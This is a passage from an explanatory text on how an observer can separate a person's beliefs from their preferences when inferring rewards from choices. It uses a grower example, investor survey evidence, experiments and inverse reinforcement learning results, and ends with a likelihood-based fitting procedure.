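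Investors who expected higher returns owned only slightly more shares. After allowing for age, gender, region, wealth and survey date, an investor whose forecast for the next year was one percentage point higher held 0.69 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares.

The standard formula for this choice comes from the economist Robert Merton:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R]-R_f}{\alpha\,\sigma^2}$$

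Here $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the return the investor expects from shares, $R_f$ is the return on a safe asset, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of share returns. The preference to infer is $\alpha$, the investor's *relative risk aversion*, which measures how much they dislike risking a given fraction of their wealth. According to the formula, one more point of expected return should raise the share by $1/(\alpha\sigma^2)$ points. With a standard deviation of 20%, $\sigma^2$ is 0.04, so

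$$\alpha=\frac{1}{0.69\times 0.04}\approx 36$$

Experiments usually find an $\alpha$ between 3 and 10. Someone with an $\alpha$ of 36 would give up about 8% of everything they own to avoid a coin toss that would make them 10% richer or 10% poorer. With an $\alpha$ of 4, they would give up about 2%.

The estimate also conflicts with how much the investors held in shares. If shares return 6 percentage points more than the safe asset on average, an investor with an $\alpha$ of 36 should keep about 4% of their money in shares, but these investors kept 67.5%. An $\alpha$ of about 2.2 would match that average holding. The formula therefore gives very different values of $\alpha$ for the same people, depending on whether the observer estimates it from how much they hold in shares or from how their holdings vary with their forecasts.

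### Why the response is weak

The problem could be the survey. People answer carelessly or round their answers, which makes stated forecasts more spread out than real ones. Dividing differences in holdings by these exaggerated differences in forecasts biases the estimated response towards zero, as Muth warned, so the observer overestimates risk aversion even if every investor chose perfectly. Giglio and colleagues asked about the next year's return in two ways, once as a single number and once as probabilities for five ranges, and used each answer to correct for errors in the other. This raised the estimated response to 1.18 and lowered the estimate of $\alpha$ to 21. If people make the same mistake in both answers, the true response is even stronger.

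Inattention and inertia also weaken people's response to their own forecasts. Someone who last traded two years ago holds a portfolio that suits an old forecast. In workplace pension plans, many people have never chosen their investments. Giglio and colleagues cite a study of Vanguard savers who were enrolled automatically. After a year, 89% still had all their money in the default option. An observer who treats doing nothing as a choice will infer strong risk aversion, or a dislike of change like the one invented for the grower.

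Changes in investors' forecasts predicted the direction and size of their trades, but not when they would trade. When an investor's forecast rose by one point between surveys, trading raised their share of equities by 0.23 points on average, and by 0.59 points among those who traded. An observer can therefore learn much more from the moments when someone makes a decision than from the months in between. But selling can trigger a tax bill, and if the observer leaves the tax out of the reward function, a sensible reluctance to sell will look like indifference to the forecast.

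Low confidence also leads the observer to infer too much risk aversion. An investor who states a forecast of 8% but doesn't trust it may act on something closer to 5%. That investor is acting on their beliefs, but the survey has recorded only the forecast and not their confidence in it.

The table shows how strongly different groups responded, after the correction for survey error, and the $\alpha$ that the standard formula would give for each.

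| Investors | Rise in share per point of expected return | Implied $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.18 | 21 |
| Trade less than 0.5% of their portfolio a month | 0.74 | 34 |
| Trade more than 4% a month | 1.76 | 14 |
| Log in less than once a month | 1.05 | 24 |
| Log in at least seven times a month | 1.64 | 15 |
| Low confidence in their forecast | 0.81 | 31 |
| Extremely confident | 1.45 | 17 |
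| Active, attentive and extremely confident, with a tax-advantaged account | 3.55 | 7 |

Giglio and colleagues found no strong link between how often people traded and how much they held in shares. This is evidence against the explanation that frequent traders mind risk less, because under the formula, if their $\alpha$ were less than half that of infrequent traders, they should own more than twice as many shares. The estimate in the last row fits the experimental evidence on risk aversion well, but it is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 4 to 26.

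Surveys can also miss a belief that affects what people do. In a randomised experiment, Gorodnichenko and Yin found that raising investors' own expectations led them to put more into the stock market, while raising their estimate of what other investors expected led them to put in less. If both beliefs rise together and a survey records only the first, investors will seem to respond less to their own expectations than they actually do.

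### A weak response with nothing in the way

The experiments in *Insensitive Investors* (Charles, Frydman and Kilic, 2022) had none of these practical obstacles. Participants saw an asset's past payoffs, then stated on a single screen what they expected its next payoff to be and how much they would pay for it. When their expected payoff rose, the price they offered rose only 63% as much in percentage terms. In a second experiment, each new participant was given the beliefs of someone from the first, presented as the true odds. The figure rose to 87%, so people acted more fully on the same beliefs when they didn't have to form them.

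Charles and colleagues argue that people are unsure how to turn a belief into a price, so they stay close to a price that usually seems reasonable. The 2024 version of *Insensitive Investors* adds that the link between expectations and actions grew stronger as expectations came closer to rational ones. People who forecast by rules of thumb may therefore also be the ones whose choices reveal least about their forecasts.

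Some experiments find a weak response, but in *Beliefs and Portfolios* (Beutel and Weber, 2025), people's hypothetical portfolio choices responded to their beliefs about as strongly as Merton's formula predicts. Dividing a portfolio may be easier than naming a price, and a hypothetical portfolio involves no taxes or existing holdings, but nobody has yet shown which of these differences explains the stronger response.

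### Giving the link its own parameter

The practical solution is to stop assuming that people act fully on their forecasts and to estimate how far they do. Charles and colleagues use a formula that also works for the grower:

$$q_t=(1-\tau)\,\bar q+\tau\,\frac{p^e_t}{c}$$

Here $\bar q$ is a default output, such as what the grower usually produces, and $\tau$ is the weight on the forecast. At $\tau=1$ the grower acts fully on the forecast, and at $\tau=0$ the forecast has no effect. The noise setting $\beta$ can't replace $\tau$, because it changes how widely output scatters but not the average response.

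Leaving out $\tau$ can bias inferred risk aversion in either direction. In a portfolio, the response to expected returns is $\tau/(\alpha\sigma^2)$, so an observer who assumes $\tau=1$ infers $\alpha/\tau$, which is too high when $\tau<1$. When people name a price for a risky asset, $\tau$ also scales down their reaction to risk, so the observer infers $\tau\alpha$, which is too low. The same person therefore appears more risk averse when choosing a portfolio than when naming a price.

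The Vanguard data alone can't determine the added parameter, because the investors' corrected response fixes only the ratio $\alpha/\tau$, at about 21. If shares return 6 points more than the safe asset, an $\alpha$ of 4 with a $\tau$ of 0.19 and a default share of 75% reproduces both the average holding and the response. So does an $\alpha$ of 2 with a $\tau$ of 0.09 and a default share of 67%. To choose between them, the observer needs other evidence about risk aversion, such as choices between lotteries with stated odds. In the asset market, where the researchers set the payoffs, $\tau$ comes out at about 0.36.

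For the grower, the default might be last season's output. Suppose the grower has naive expectations but moves output only a fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the best level each season:

$$q_t=(1-\tau)\,q_{t-1}+\tau\,\frac{p_{t-1}}{c}$$

If a grower has adaptive expectations and acts on them fully, their behavior follows the same equation, with $\phi$ in place of $\tau$. We can infer the right $c$ from the ledger in either case, but we can't tell whether the grower is slow to change their mind or slow to act. The difference matters to an adviser because a reliable price forecast would help the adaptive grower at once, whereas a grower who is slow to act would still take several seasons to respond.

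A single written forecast could distinguish an adaptive grower from a naive one. After one season at a price of 60 instead of 40, an adaptive grower with $\phi=0.65$ would write 53 and a naive one 60. To estimate $\tau$ well, the observer needs a forecast from before each choice, preferably asked for in two ways, and a record of whether the grower made a fresh decision that season. If the default is last season's output, a price that stays fixed for long enough also reveals the effort-cost parameter $c$, because output eventually reaches $p/c$. If the default is a fixed habit, output never reaches $p/c$, and the observer needs separate evidence about $c$.

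It also helps if something outside the person changes the forecast, since people with different forecasts may also differ in other ways. *Beliefs About the Stock Market and Investment Choices* (2026) reports an experiment with clients of an online bank. The researchers told half of them that, historically, one period's stock returns had been almost no help in predicting the next period's. Among clients who had expected falls to reverse, this information changed their forecasts and led them to buy significantly less equity with real money during the Covid-19 crash months later.

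An observer with only the ledger can still report $c$ for several values of $\tau$. For example, if output rises by 0.25 units for each unit of expected price and the default is a fixed habit, $c$ is 4 for a grower who acts fully on the forecast and 2 for one who acts on it only halfway.

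## Collecting data that separate beliefs from preferences

A grower whose output follows the price slowly may be slow to revise forecasts, may be slow to act on them, or may simply dislike change. That dislike is a real preference, which an adviser ought to respect. Even with a very long ledger, an observer may be unable to tell these explanations apart, and so needs other kinds of data.

### Growers with the same ledger

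The adaptive grower with $c=2$ and $\phi=0.65$ always produces half the forecast, so dividing the forecasting rule by 2 gives a rule for output:

$$q_{t+1}=0.35\,q_t+0.325\,p_t$$

Now take a grower with naive expectations, the same $c$ and a real dislike of change, which costs $\frac{m}{2}(q-q_t)^2$ as before. The best output is the point where the price just covers the cost of one more unit, $p_t=2q+m(q-q_t)$, which gives

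$$q_{t+1}=\frac{p_t+m\,q_t}{2+m}$$

With $m=1.077$, this equation is the same as the adaptive grower's. Every adaptive grower has a double of this kind, with $m=c(1-\phi)/\phi$. The equations still match if the double plans many seasons ahead. The only difference is the value of $m$, which has to be 1.61 if each season counts for 95% as much as the one before.

Econometricians know this as the problem of distinguishing *adaptive expectations* from *partial adjustment*, in which people move only part of the way towards the output they want. Partial adjustment leads to an equation of the same form as Nerlove's model of cotton, wheat and corn growers, so a good fit to past prices and harvests doesn't show that farmers forecast adaptively.

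A trusted price announcement can separate the two growers. Suppose the price has been 40 for years, and a buyer they both trust announces that it will be 60 from next season. Both growers now forecast 60, whatever rule they normally use. The adaptive grower raises output from 20 to 30 at once. The grower who dislikes change produces $(60+1.077\times 20)/3.077=26.5$ and takes several more seasons to get close to 30.

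The table adds a third grower, who has naive expectations and no dislike of change but moves output only 65% of the way towards the best level each season.

| Event | Adaptive | Dislikes change | Slow to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rises from 40 to 60 by surprise: output a season later | 26.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Trusted promise of 60: output in the first season | 30 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Flood cuts output to 10 while the price stays at 40: output a season later | 20 | 16.5 | 16.5 |

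The flood distinguishes the adaptive grower from the other two because it changes output without changing the price. The adaptive grower still forecasts 40, so output returns to 20, while the other two start from the 10 units they have just produced. Small planting errors provide the same information, so a long enough ledger could in principle separate the growers without a flood. But an illness that lowers output for two seasons would look the same as a dislike of change.

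Neither event distinguishes a dislike of change from slowness to act, but a small payment might. After the promise, a grower who dislikes change would be 18.8 worse off going straight to 30 instead of 26.5, so a bonus of 10 for producing 30 wouldn't be enough. A grower who is merely slow to act would gain from producing 30 even without the bonus, and the offer may prompt them to reconsider.

The promise is useful only if the growers believe it. If they ignore it, both keep forecasting 40 and producing 20, and the observer still cannot tell which is which. A signed contract at 60 is better evidence because neither grower has to forecast the price.

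### Why more of the same choices won't help

The same problem arises in almost any model of repeated choice. Suppose a grower sees a low, middle or high price each season, then either plants a field or leaves it fallow. With unlimited data, an observer would learn three numbers, the probability of planting at each price. Even if we assume that fallow land is worth zero, there are 16 unknowns: three rewards for planting, the weight the grower puts on the future, and 12 probabilities for what the grower expects to happen after each price and action.

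*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the August 2026 survey by Pranjal Rawat and John Rust, gives the general version of this count. Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone do not determine the rewards and beliefs behind them, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out in 2002 how much is missing. If the observer knows how much weight the person puts on the future, the distribution of the random influences on choice, the person's beliefs, and the reward for one action in every situation, the choices determine the remaining rewards. Most studies get the beliefs by assuming rational expectations.

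Correct beliefs alone would not be enough. For any function $h$ of the situation, the reward

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}h(s')\,p(s'\mid s,a)-h(s)$$

leads to the same choices as $r$. It adds a bonus for reaching each new situation and takes it back when the person moves on, so the bonuses cancel out over time. They stop cancelling if the probabilities $p$ change. Two rewards that fit the old market equally well can therefore predict different behaviour in a new one.

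Fixing the reward for one action, such as zero for fallow land, removes this freedom, but the fixed value may be wrong. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, explain that in models of firms that enter and leave a market, a wrong value doesn't affect predictions about a subsidy of known size, but it can badly bias predictions about a change in the odds of future conditions, and can even give them the wrong sign. A better price forecast changes the odds a grower acts on, so an adviser's prediction of its effect could be biased in the same way.

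### Whether simplicity can decide

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't infer a person's preferences by choosing the simplest explanation that fits their behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner*, which is any procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes forecasting rules, biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows how the world works and what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. For every possible reward function, there is then some planner that produces exactly the observed behaviour.

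They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By that measure, three absurd explanations of the grower are among the simplest available:

- The grower wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The grower wants only to do exactly what they do.
- The grower hates doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst action.

Given a description of the behaviour, a programmer could build any of these explanations with a few extra instructions. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length. In the mirror image of the sensible explanation for the grower, the grower hates money, loves effort and reliably chooses the worst output by those standards, so an assistant that accepted it would try to ruin the grower.

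Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are nearly as short as possible if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer. In support, they argue that a sensible explanation must specify how strong each bias is in each setting, that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and that centuries of work on human rationality haven't produced a simple formula.

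Critics have disputed this step because human behaviour is itself complicated, so a complicated mixture of wants and biases could still be the shortest way to generate it. The same argument also seems to imply that simplicity is useless in physics, since a physicist could treat the whole history of the universe as its starting conditions and add laws that do nothing. Few people draw that conclusion about physics.

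These replies weaken the conjecture, but they don't deal with the mirror image. A program that picks the smallest number is just as short as one that picks the largest, so the observer can't use simplicity to infer that the grower likes money and has to assume it. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what people want or how well they plan that can't come from observation alone. They point out that people routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share many such assumptions.

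Assuming that the grower likes money and dislikes effort rules out the mirror image, but not a dislike of change, which is a reasonable preference. To rule that out, the observer needs a further assumption or a better source of data.

### A short list of rules and a moving price

The simplest further assumption is that the grower uses one of a few forecasting rules and has no preferences beyond those in the formula. If the rule is adaptive, the observer estimates how next season's output depends on this season's price (coefficient $a$) and output (coefficient $b$). Then $\phi=1-b$ and $c=(1-b)/a$. With the figures above, $c=0.65/0.325=2$.

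The data can separate beliefs from preferences only if the price changes, because at a steady price all adaptive growers with the same $c$ end up producing the same amount, whatever their $\phi$. A lasting jump is the most useful change, because after a surprise rise a naive grower goes straight to the new output, an adaptive grower approaches it gradually, and a trend-follower overshoots it.

A short list and plenty of price movement can still leave $c$ unknown. A grower with the mean-reverting rule produces

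$$q_{t+1}=\frac{(1-k)\,m}{c}+\frac{k}{c}\,p_t$$

where $m$ is now the price the grower regards as normal. The ledger reveals an intercept and a slope, but there are three unknowns. A grower with $c=2$ and $k=0.5$ who thinks 50 is normal always produces $12.5+0.25p_t$. So does a grower with $c=2.4$ and $k=0.6$ who thinks 75 is normal. If the observer is willing to assume that the grower knows the true average price, the problem disappears, because the forecast at that price is correct and $c$ is the average price divided by the output it leads to.

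Watching the grower in a second market may help less than expected. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch that observing someone in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the reward function up to a constant. But the proof assumes that people know the dynamics of each environment. A grower who forecasts the last price in both markets acts as if the two had the same dynamics, even if the price is a random walk in one and scatters around 100 in the other. The second market then adds price data but not the difference in beliefs that the proof requires.

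The observer can also study the forecasting rule in a setting where the reward is already known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Axel Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Given this reward and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer from a player's serves how the player thinks serve direction affects the chance of winning. They attribute the players' suboptimal choices to distorted beliefs. The reward is also known in learning-to-forecast experiments, because the researchers set the payoffs. To apply a rule from such a setting to a farm, the observer has to assume that the person forecasts the same way there, but people often change rules between markets.

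### Asking people what they expect

The economist Charles Manski pointed out in 1993 that many combinations of expectations and preferences can explain the same choices, and he has long argued that researchers should ask people what they expect. If the grower writes down a forecast for each season, the observer can calculate $c$ by dividing the forecast by output, without knowing the forecasting rule. The forecasts also separate the adaptive grower from the double who dislikes change, because only the adaptive grower's forecasts lag behind the price.

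Economists have used such data for decisions with much longer horizons. *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2018) mentions models of saving that use people's own expectations about retirement age, lifespan and Social Security, as well as models of schooling and smoking. It also cites research finding that people's beliefs about their chances of survival differed so much from actuarial tables that the young saved 30% too little and retired people spent their savings 15% too slowly. An observer who assumed their beliefs were correct would have concluded that the young cared little about the future and the old cared a lot about leaving money behind.

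The observer has to ask for the forecasts that matter to the decision. For a grower too small to affect the price, one forecast is enough, because the price will be the same whatever they plant. Someone deciding whether to take a job expects one income with the job and another without it, and the observer needs both forecasts, including the one for the option the person turns down. People who dislike risk also respond to how uncertain the outcome is, so besides asking a grower for a single price forecast, the observer should ask how likely the price is to fall in each of several ranges.

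Written forecasts help only if people act on them, and evidence shows that investors often do so only partly. Many old records also contain no forecasts, and it is too late to ask for them.

### Offering bets and contracts

People can reveal a forecast without being asked for one. Suppose that, after one season at 60, a buyer offers a guaranteed price of 56 for the next crop. The adaptive grower accepts because he expects 53, while the double who dislikes change expects 60 and refuses. Offers at different prices would narrow down each forecast. The method assumes that neither grower minds risk, because a grower who dislikes risk might take a sure 56 while expecting 60.

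Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, gives a general theory of this kind of evidence. In one example, an employer at a job fair hires from two groups. Members of both groups succeed at the job half the time, but the employer hires one group more often. The employer may wrongly expect that group to do better, or may prefer its members. An observer can't tell which from hiring rates alone. Duraj proves that the observer can separate false beliefs from tastes by watching choices from many different sets of options and recording the outcomes. For instance, how the employer bets on a new employee's success depends on the employer's beliefs, not on which group the employer prefers.

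Separating beliefs from preferences this way requires people to value a prize equally whatever outcome it comes with. An employer who would be embarrassed to win money because an employee failed doesn't meet that condition. The theory also assumes far more variety in the options than most records contain, so the observer would usually have to create that variety.

### Changing what people expect

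Comparing growers who have different forecasts can mislead, since a cheerful grower may both expect high prices and enjoy the work. If the observer gives a market report to growers chosen at random, those who get it should have the same tastes on average as those who don't. Dividing the difference in the two groups' average forecasts by the difference in their average output gives $c$, as long as growers act fully on what they expect. If the report raises the average forecast by 10 and average output by 5, $c$ is 2.

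The calculation assumes that the report affects output only through the price forecast. Choukhmane and Earnest's *Correlated Beliefs* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. They surveyed households about ten subjects, including inflation, interest rates, employment and survival, and found that three factors account for 53% of the variation in the answers. People who differ in one expectation therefore tend to differ in others. In the paper's model of saving, housing and work over a lifetime, these correlations usually weaken the effect of any one expectation on behaviour.

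A report of rising crop prices might, for example, lead growers to expect fertiliser to become more expensive too. If the report raises the price forecast by 10 and the expected cost of materials by 4 for each unit produced, output rises by only 3. An observer who assumed that expected costs hadn't changed would infer a $c$ of 3.3 instead of 2. Asking growers about costs as well as prices, before and after the report, would reveal the change. *Correlated Beliefs* reports results for a simulated lifetime and for differences between people, so it doesn't show how much news about one thing changes beliefs about another.

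The observer also learns little from an information experiment about how growers forecast without a report. For that, they need forecasts from the group that didn't receive one.

### Events that affect beliefs but not tastes

When the observer can't run an experiment, an outside event may still separate beliefs from preferences. A frost that destroys crops in another region should raise a grower's price forecast without changing how much the grower dislikes effort. Economists call the assumption that the event has no other effect an *exclusion restriction*.

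*Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* (Aguirregabiria and Magesan, 2020) studies what firms believe about their rivals by using a variable that matters to a firm only because it affects what a rival will do. In a simplified example, a restaurant chain is deciding which towns to enter, and some are closer than others to a rival's warehouse. The distance affects the rival's costs, but it matters to the chain only because it changes the chance that the rival will open there. Suppose the rival opens in 80% of near towns, 50% of those at a medium distance and 20% of far ones.

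If the chain's beliefs are correct, the logarithm of its odds of entering should rise by the same amount from near to middling towns as from middling to far ones, because the chance of meeting the rival falls by 30 percentage points at each step. Suppose the log odds rise by 0.6 and then by only 0.2. The chain must be wrong about at least one kind of town. If the observer knows that the chain's beliefs about near and middling towns are correct, then 0.6 is the effect of 30 points, and 0.2 must be the effect of 10. The chain apparently thinks that the rival will open in 40% of far towns, twice the true figure.

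Aguirregabiria and Magesan prove that an exclusion restriction of this kind lets researchers test whether beliefs are correct. To recover the beliefs and payoffs, researchers also need reliable knowledge of the beliefs at two values of the special variable. Aguirregabiria and colleagues report significant evidence from this method that Burger King's beliefs about McDonald's in Britain were biased. Assuming that those beliefs were correct made competition seem much less important than it was. The invented chain shows why. From near to far towns, the log odds rise by 0.8 over 60 points, which makes the rival's effect look a third smaller than it is.

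The restaurant study concerns numbers of stores, but Aguirregabiria has extended the approach to continuous choices such as prices and quantities, and a grower chooses a quantity. A grower who acts fully on forecasts is an easier case, because a single trustworthy forecast gives $c$. Multiplying output in any other season by $c$ then gives the forecast for that season. If habit fixes part of the grower's output, the observer needs two trustworthy forecasts with different values.

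An exclusion restriction is only as credible as the argument for it. The frost might also lead buyers to offer the grower better terms, or frighten the grower into planting less. In either case the restriction would fail, and more seasons of data wouldn't reveal the failure.

### Recovering beliefs from choices alone

In some cases, choices reveal both beliefs and preferences with no survey or experiment. An, Hu and Xiao (2021), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, proved this for people who make a series of decisions without necessarily having rational expectations. Their method for decisions with a known end date relies on the fact that the future matters less as the end approaches. With two actions $i$ and $K$, the log of the odds of choosing $i$ is

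$$\log\frac{P_t(i\mid x)}{P_t(K\mid x)}=u(x,i)-u(x,K)+\gamma\sum_{x'}\big[s(x'\mid x,i)-s(x'\mid x,K)\big]V_{t+1}(x')$$

Here $u$ is the immediate reward, $s$ is the person's belief about what each action leads to, and $V_{t+1}$ is the value of being in each situation next period. If tastes and beliefs stay fixed, choices can change over time only because $V_{t+1}$ changes.

A tenant decides each year whether to prune an orchard. In the last year of the lease, pruning can't benefit the tenant later, and the log odds of pruning are $-1$. A year earlier they are 0.5. The difference of 1.5 is what the tenant expects to gain next year by pruning now. If an observer knows that a healthy orchard is worth 5 more to the tenant in the final year than a neglected one, and ignores discounting, the observer can infer that the tenant believes pruning raises the chance of a healthy orchard by 30 percentage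 points.

An and colleagues assume that the observer knows how much weight people give the future and the distribution of random influences on choice, and that people don't revise their beliefs about how the world works. The observer must also know the person's beliefs about what would follow one action in at least one situation. With three possible situations, the proof needs six consecutive periods of data, or four if the observer knows those beliefs for every situation. When there is no end date, the method needs another variable that people forecast correctly and that affects their reward linearly.

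The method also requires the person to believe that different actions lead to sufficiently different futures. A small grower's planting has no effect on next season's price, so the bracket in the formula is zero, and we cannot infer the grower's price forecasts from their behavior as the end date approaches. The method suits beliefs about the consequences of one's own actions, such as pruning or taking a job.

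In the 2018 version, the researchers applied the method to American women's decisions about paid work. Low-income households seemed too optimistic about their income rising. The model predicted that with correct expectations, women in low- and middle-income households would work more and those in high-income households would work less. Because the method infers beliefs from choices alone, a mistake in any of its assumptions could appear as a bias in the beliefs. Surveying even a few of the households would be a valuable check.

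Preferences are sometimes easier to recover than beliefs. *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models* (Kristensen and Zhu, 2026) studies one-off choices by people who can learn more about their options by spending money or attention. With enough variation in the data, the observer can recover the main part of the payoffs without knowing what people believed at the start. Recovering those initial beliefs requires either that people don't differ in ways the observer can't see or that their beliefs aren't too far from the truth. The result is more encouraging for the study of shoppers, who can examine a product before buying it, than for the study of growers, who can't look up next season's price.

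### How far the two fields have come

Rawat and Rust find relatively little work in economics or computer science on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality. They also find relatively little on telling whether someone chooses badly because they can't work out the best action or because they have false beliefs. They point to tennis and some laboratory experiments as cases where researchers have traced poor choices to beliefs.

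Some newer methods, called *model-free*, use recorded changes in the world directly, so the researcher doesn't have to write down how the world changes. This is convenient for large problems, but it treats what happened as what people expected, on average. Rawat and Rust warn that such methods therefore implicitly assume rational expectations.

More data of the same kind doesn't separate beliefs from preferences. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of inferred the preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. But if drivers avoid a road because they wrongly think it is slow, more trips by the same drivers would make it look more certain that they dislike the road.

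Rawat and Rust cite cases in which economists fitted a structural model to the control group of a field experiment and correctly predicted how the treated group would behave. Some predictions are reliable even when several reward functions fit the data. But the survey concludes that correct predictions about new conditions depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

### What to collect first

An observer with a limited budget should start with the data that need the fewest assumptions about how the grower forecasts:

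1. **Decisions at a guaranteed price.** A contract signed before planting makes the forecast irrelevant. One that lasts several seasons also shows whether output jumps to its new level or creeps towards it.
2. **A forecast before every ordinary decision.** The observer should ask about costs as well as prices, and write the answers down before the outcome is known. Two or three seasons of forecasts can be enough to rule out some of the explanations that the ledger allows.
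3. **A diary of news and accidents.** Promises, rumours, floods and illnesses cost little to record at the time and are hard to reconstruct later. Without the diary, the observer may mistake an announced price rise for a surprise.
4. **Seasons around a lasting price change.** These show most clearly which rule the grower uses, especially if the record includes both a rise and a fall.
5. **Randomised information.** This is worth the expense when there are many growers and their forecasts may be related to their tastes. A single grower can't be in both groups, though the observer can randomise the seasons in which that grower receives a report.
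6. **Outside events such as a distant frost.** The observer can't arrange these, and has to defend the claim that they affect only beliefs.
7. **More ordinary seasons.** These make the estimates more precise once the observer has settled on a model, but an adaptive grower and a grower who dislikes change can go on producing the same output for decades.

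## Fitting the forecasting rule and the preferences together

The observer still has to turn the ledger, the diary and a few written forecasts into estimates. Algebra is enough if the grower never slips and the observer already knows the rule. Real records contain slips and are consistent with several rules, so the observer needs a model that gives a probability to everything in the record.

### The procedure

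1. Add the grower's current forecast to the description of the situation. A trend-follower's situation also includes the last two prices.
2. Write down the rule that updates the forecast. For the adaptive grower it is $p^e_{t+1}=p^e_t+\phi\,(p_t-p^e_t)$.
3. Work out how the grower would choose, given that forecast and a candidate value of $c$. A noisily rational grower's output follows a bell curve around $p^e_t/c$ with variance $1/(\beta c)$.
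4. Multiply together the probabilities of all the recorded outputs and all the written forecasts.
5. Search for the values of $c$, $\phi$ and the noise settings that make this product largest, or sample values in proportion to their posterior probability.
6. Repeat for each candidate rule, and compare.

The product in step 4 is the *likelihood*. If $z_t$ is a forecast that the grower wrote down, with a typical error of $\sigma$, and $\mathcal N(x;m,v)$ is the height at $x$ of a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $v$, then

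$$L(c,\phi,\beta,\sigma)=\prod_t \mathcal N\!\Big(q_t;\ \frac{p^e_t}{c},\ \frac{1}{\beta c}\Big)\ \prod_{t\,\in\,\text{written}}\mathcal N\big(z_t;\ p^e_t,\ \sigma^2\big)$$

Every $p^e_t$ in this formula comes from the recorded prices, $\phi$ and a starting forecast. If the grower only partly acts on forecasts, $p^e_t/c$ becomes $(1-\tau)\bar q+\tau p^e_t/c$.

The formula has no term for the probability of the prices. The usual likelihood in economics, as Rawat and Rust set it out, multiplies the probability of each action by the probability of each change in the situation, and it uses the same transition probabilities for how the world works and for what people expect. Here the two have to be separate, because the market generates the prices while people's expectations come from the rule.

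*On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) models people in laboratory tasks using the same parts: a belief state, a function that updates it, a function that turns beliefs into values, and a function that turns values into decisions. In one example, a person learns by trial and error which option gives rewards. Before each choice, the model updates the person's belief from the previous belief, the last action and the last reward.

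For a grower who plants one season at a time, step 3 is a single division. It is much harder when today's choice affects later seasons, because the observer has to solve the grower's whole planning problem for every candidate $c$ and $\phi$. Economists do this with a *nested fixed point algorithm*, in which an outer loop tries parameter values and an inner loop solves the planning problem for each. Adding the forecast makes the inner loop much slower. If the observer rounds forecasts to 50 levels, there are 50 times as many situations, and the work in one standard solution step rises with the cube of the number of situations, so it could grow 125,000-fold unless the software exploits the structure of the problem. A popular shortcut avoids solving the problem repeatedly by estimating the choice probabilities for each situation directly from the data. But the observer then has to know which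 situation the grower was in, which is impossible without first choosing a $\phi$.

### Three entries in a ledger

Suppose the price has been 40 for years and then rises to 60 by surprise. The ledger shows prices of 40, 60 and 60, followed by outputs of 20, 26.5 and 28.775. For the adaptive grower, whose output follows $q_{t+1}=a\,p_t+b\,q_t$, the two seasons after the rise give

$$26.5=60a+20b,\qquad 28.775=60a+26.5b$$

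Subtracting one equation from the other gives $2.275=6.5b$, so $b=0.35$ and $a=0.325$. Then $\phi=1-b=0.65$ and $c=(1-b)/a=2$. The first entry is an independent check on $c$, since a grower who has settled at 20 units with a steady price of 40 must have $c=40/20=2$.

An error of less than 2% in the last output changes $\phi$ by about 12% but $c$ by only about 4%. If that output had been half a unit lower, the same algebra would have given a $\phi$ of 0.73 and a $c$ of 2.07. If it had been half a unit higher, the estimates would have been 0.57 and 1.91.

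More data would average out such errors if the observer used the full likelihood. The shortcut of regressing each output on the one before stays biased however much data there is. When an adaptive grower accidentally plants too much, the slip changes that season's output but not the next season's forecast, so output is a noisy measure of the forecast behind it. Suppose prices scatter independently around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and slips have a standard deviation of 4 around a typical output of 50. Even with unlimited data, the regression would then give a $\phi$ of 0.76 instead of 0.65. It would still give a $c$ of 2.00, because the average price and average output almost determine $c$. The shortcut may therefore be good enough for an observer who only wants $c$, but one who wants to predict the grower's next forecast should track forecasts from prices, as in step 2.

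### The wrong family of rules

The table gives the results when an observer fits different rules to the same three outputs by least squares. The typical miss is the root mean square error.

| Assumed rule | Inferred $c$ | Fitted coefficient | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct expectations (observer thinks the buyer announced the rise) | 2.39 | None | 3.72 |
| Naive | 2.14 | None | 1.24 |
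| Mean-reverting, normal price 50 | 2.10 | $k=0.80$ | 0.93 |
| Trend-following | 2.06 | $g=-0.27$ | 0.39 |
| Adaptive | 2.00 | $\phi=0.65$ | 0 |

Any rule that uses past prices gets within 7% of the right answer here, whereas assuming correct expectations is off by almost 20%. But the trend-following fit is a little alarming because, although it is accurate to within 0.4 units, it describes a grower who expects about a quarter of every price change to reverse, and this grower doesn't expect that.

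The mistake can be worse when the observer fits the adaptive rule to a trend-follower's outputs. A trend-follower with $g=1.3$ and $c=2$ would have produced 20, 43 and 30. Fitted to those outputs, the adaptive rule has $\phi$ at its upper limit of 1 and $c$ at 1.70. An estimate at the edge of its range is a good sign that the observer has chosen the wrong family of rules.

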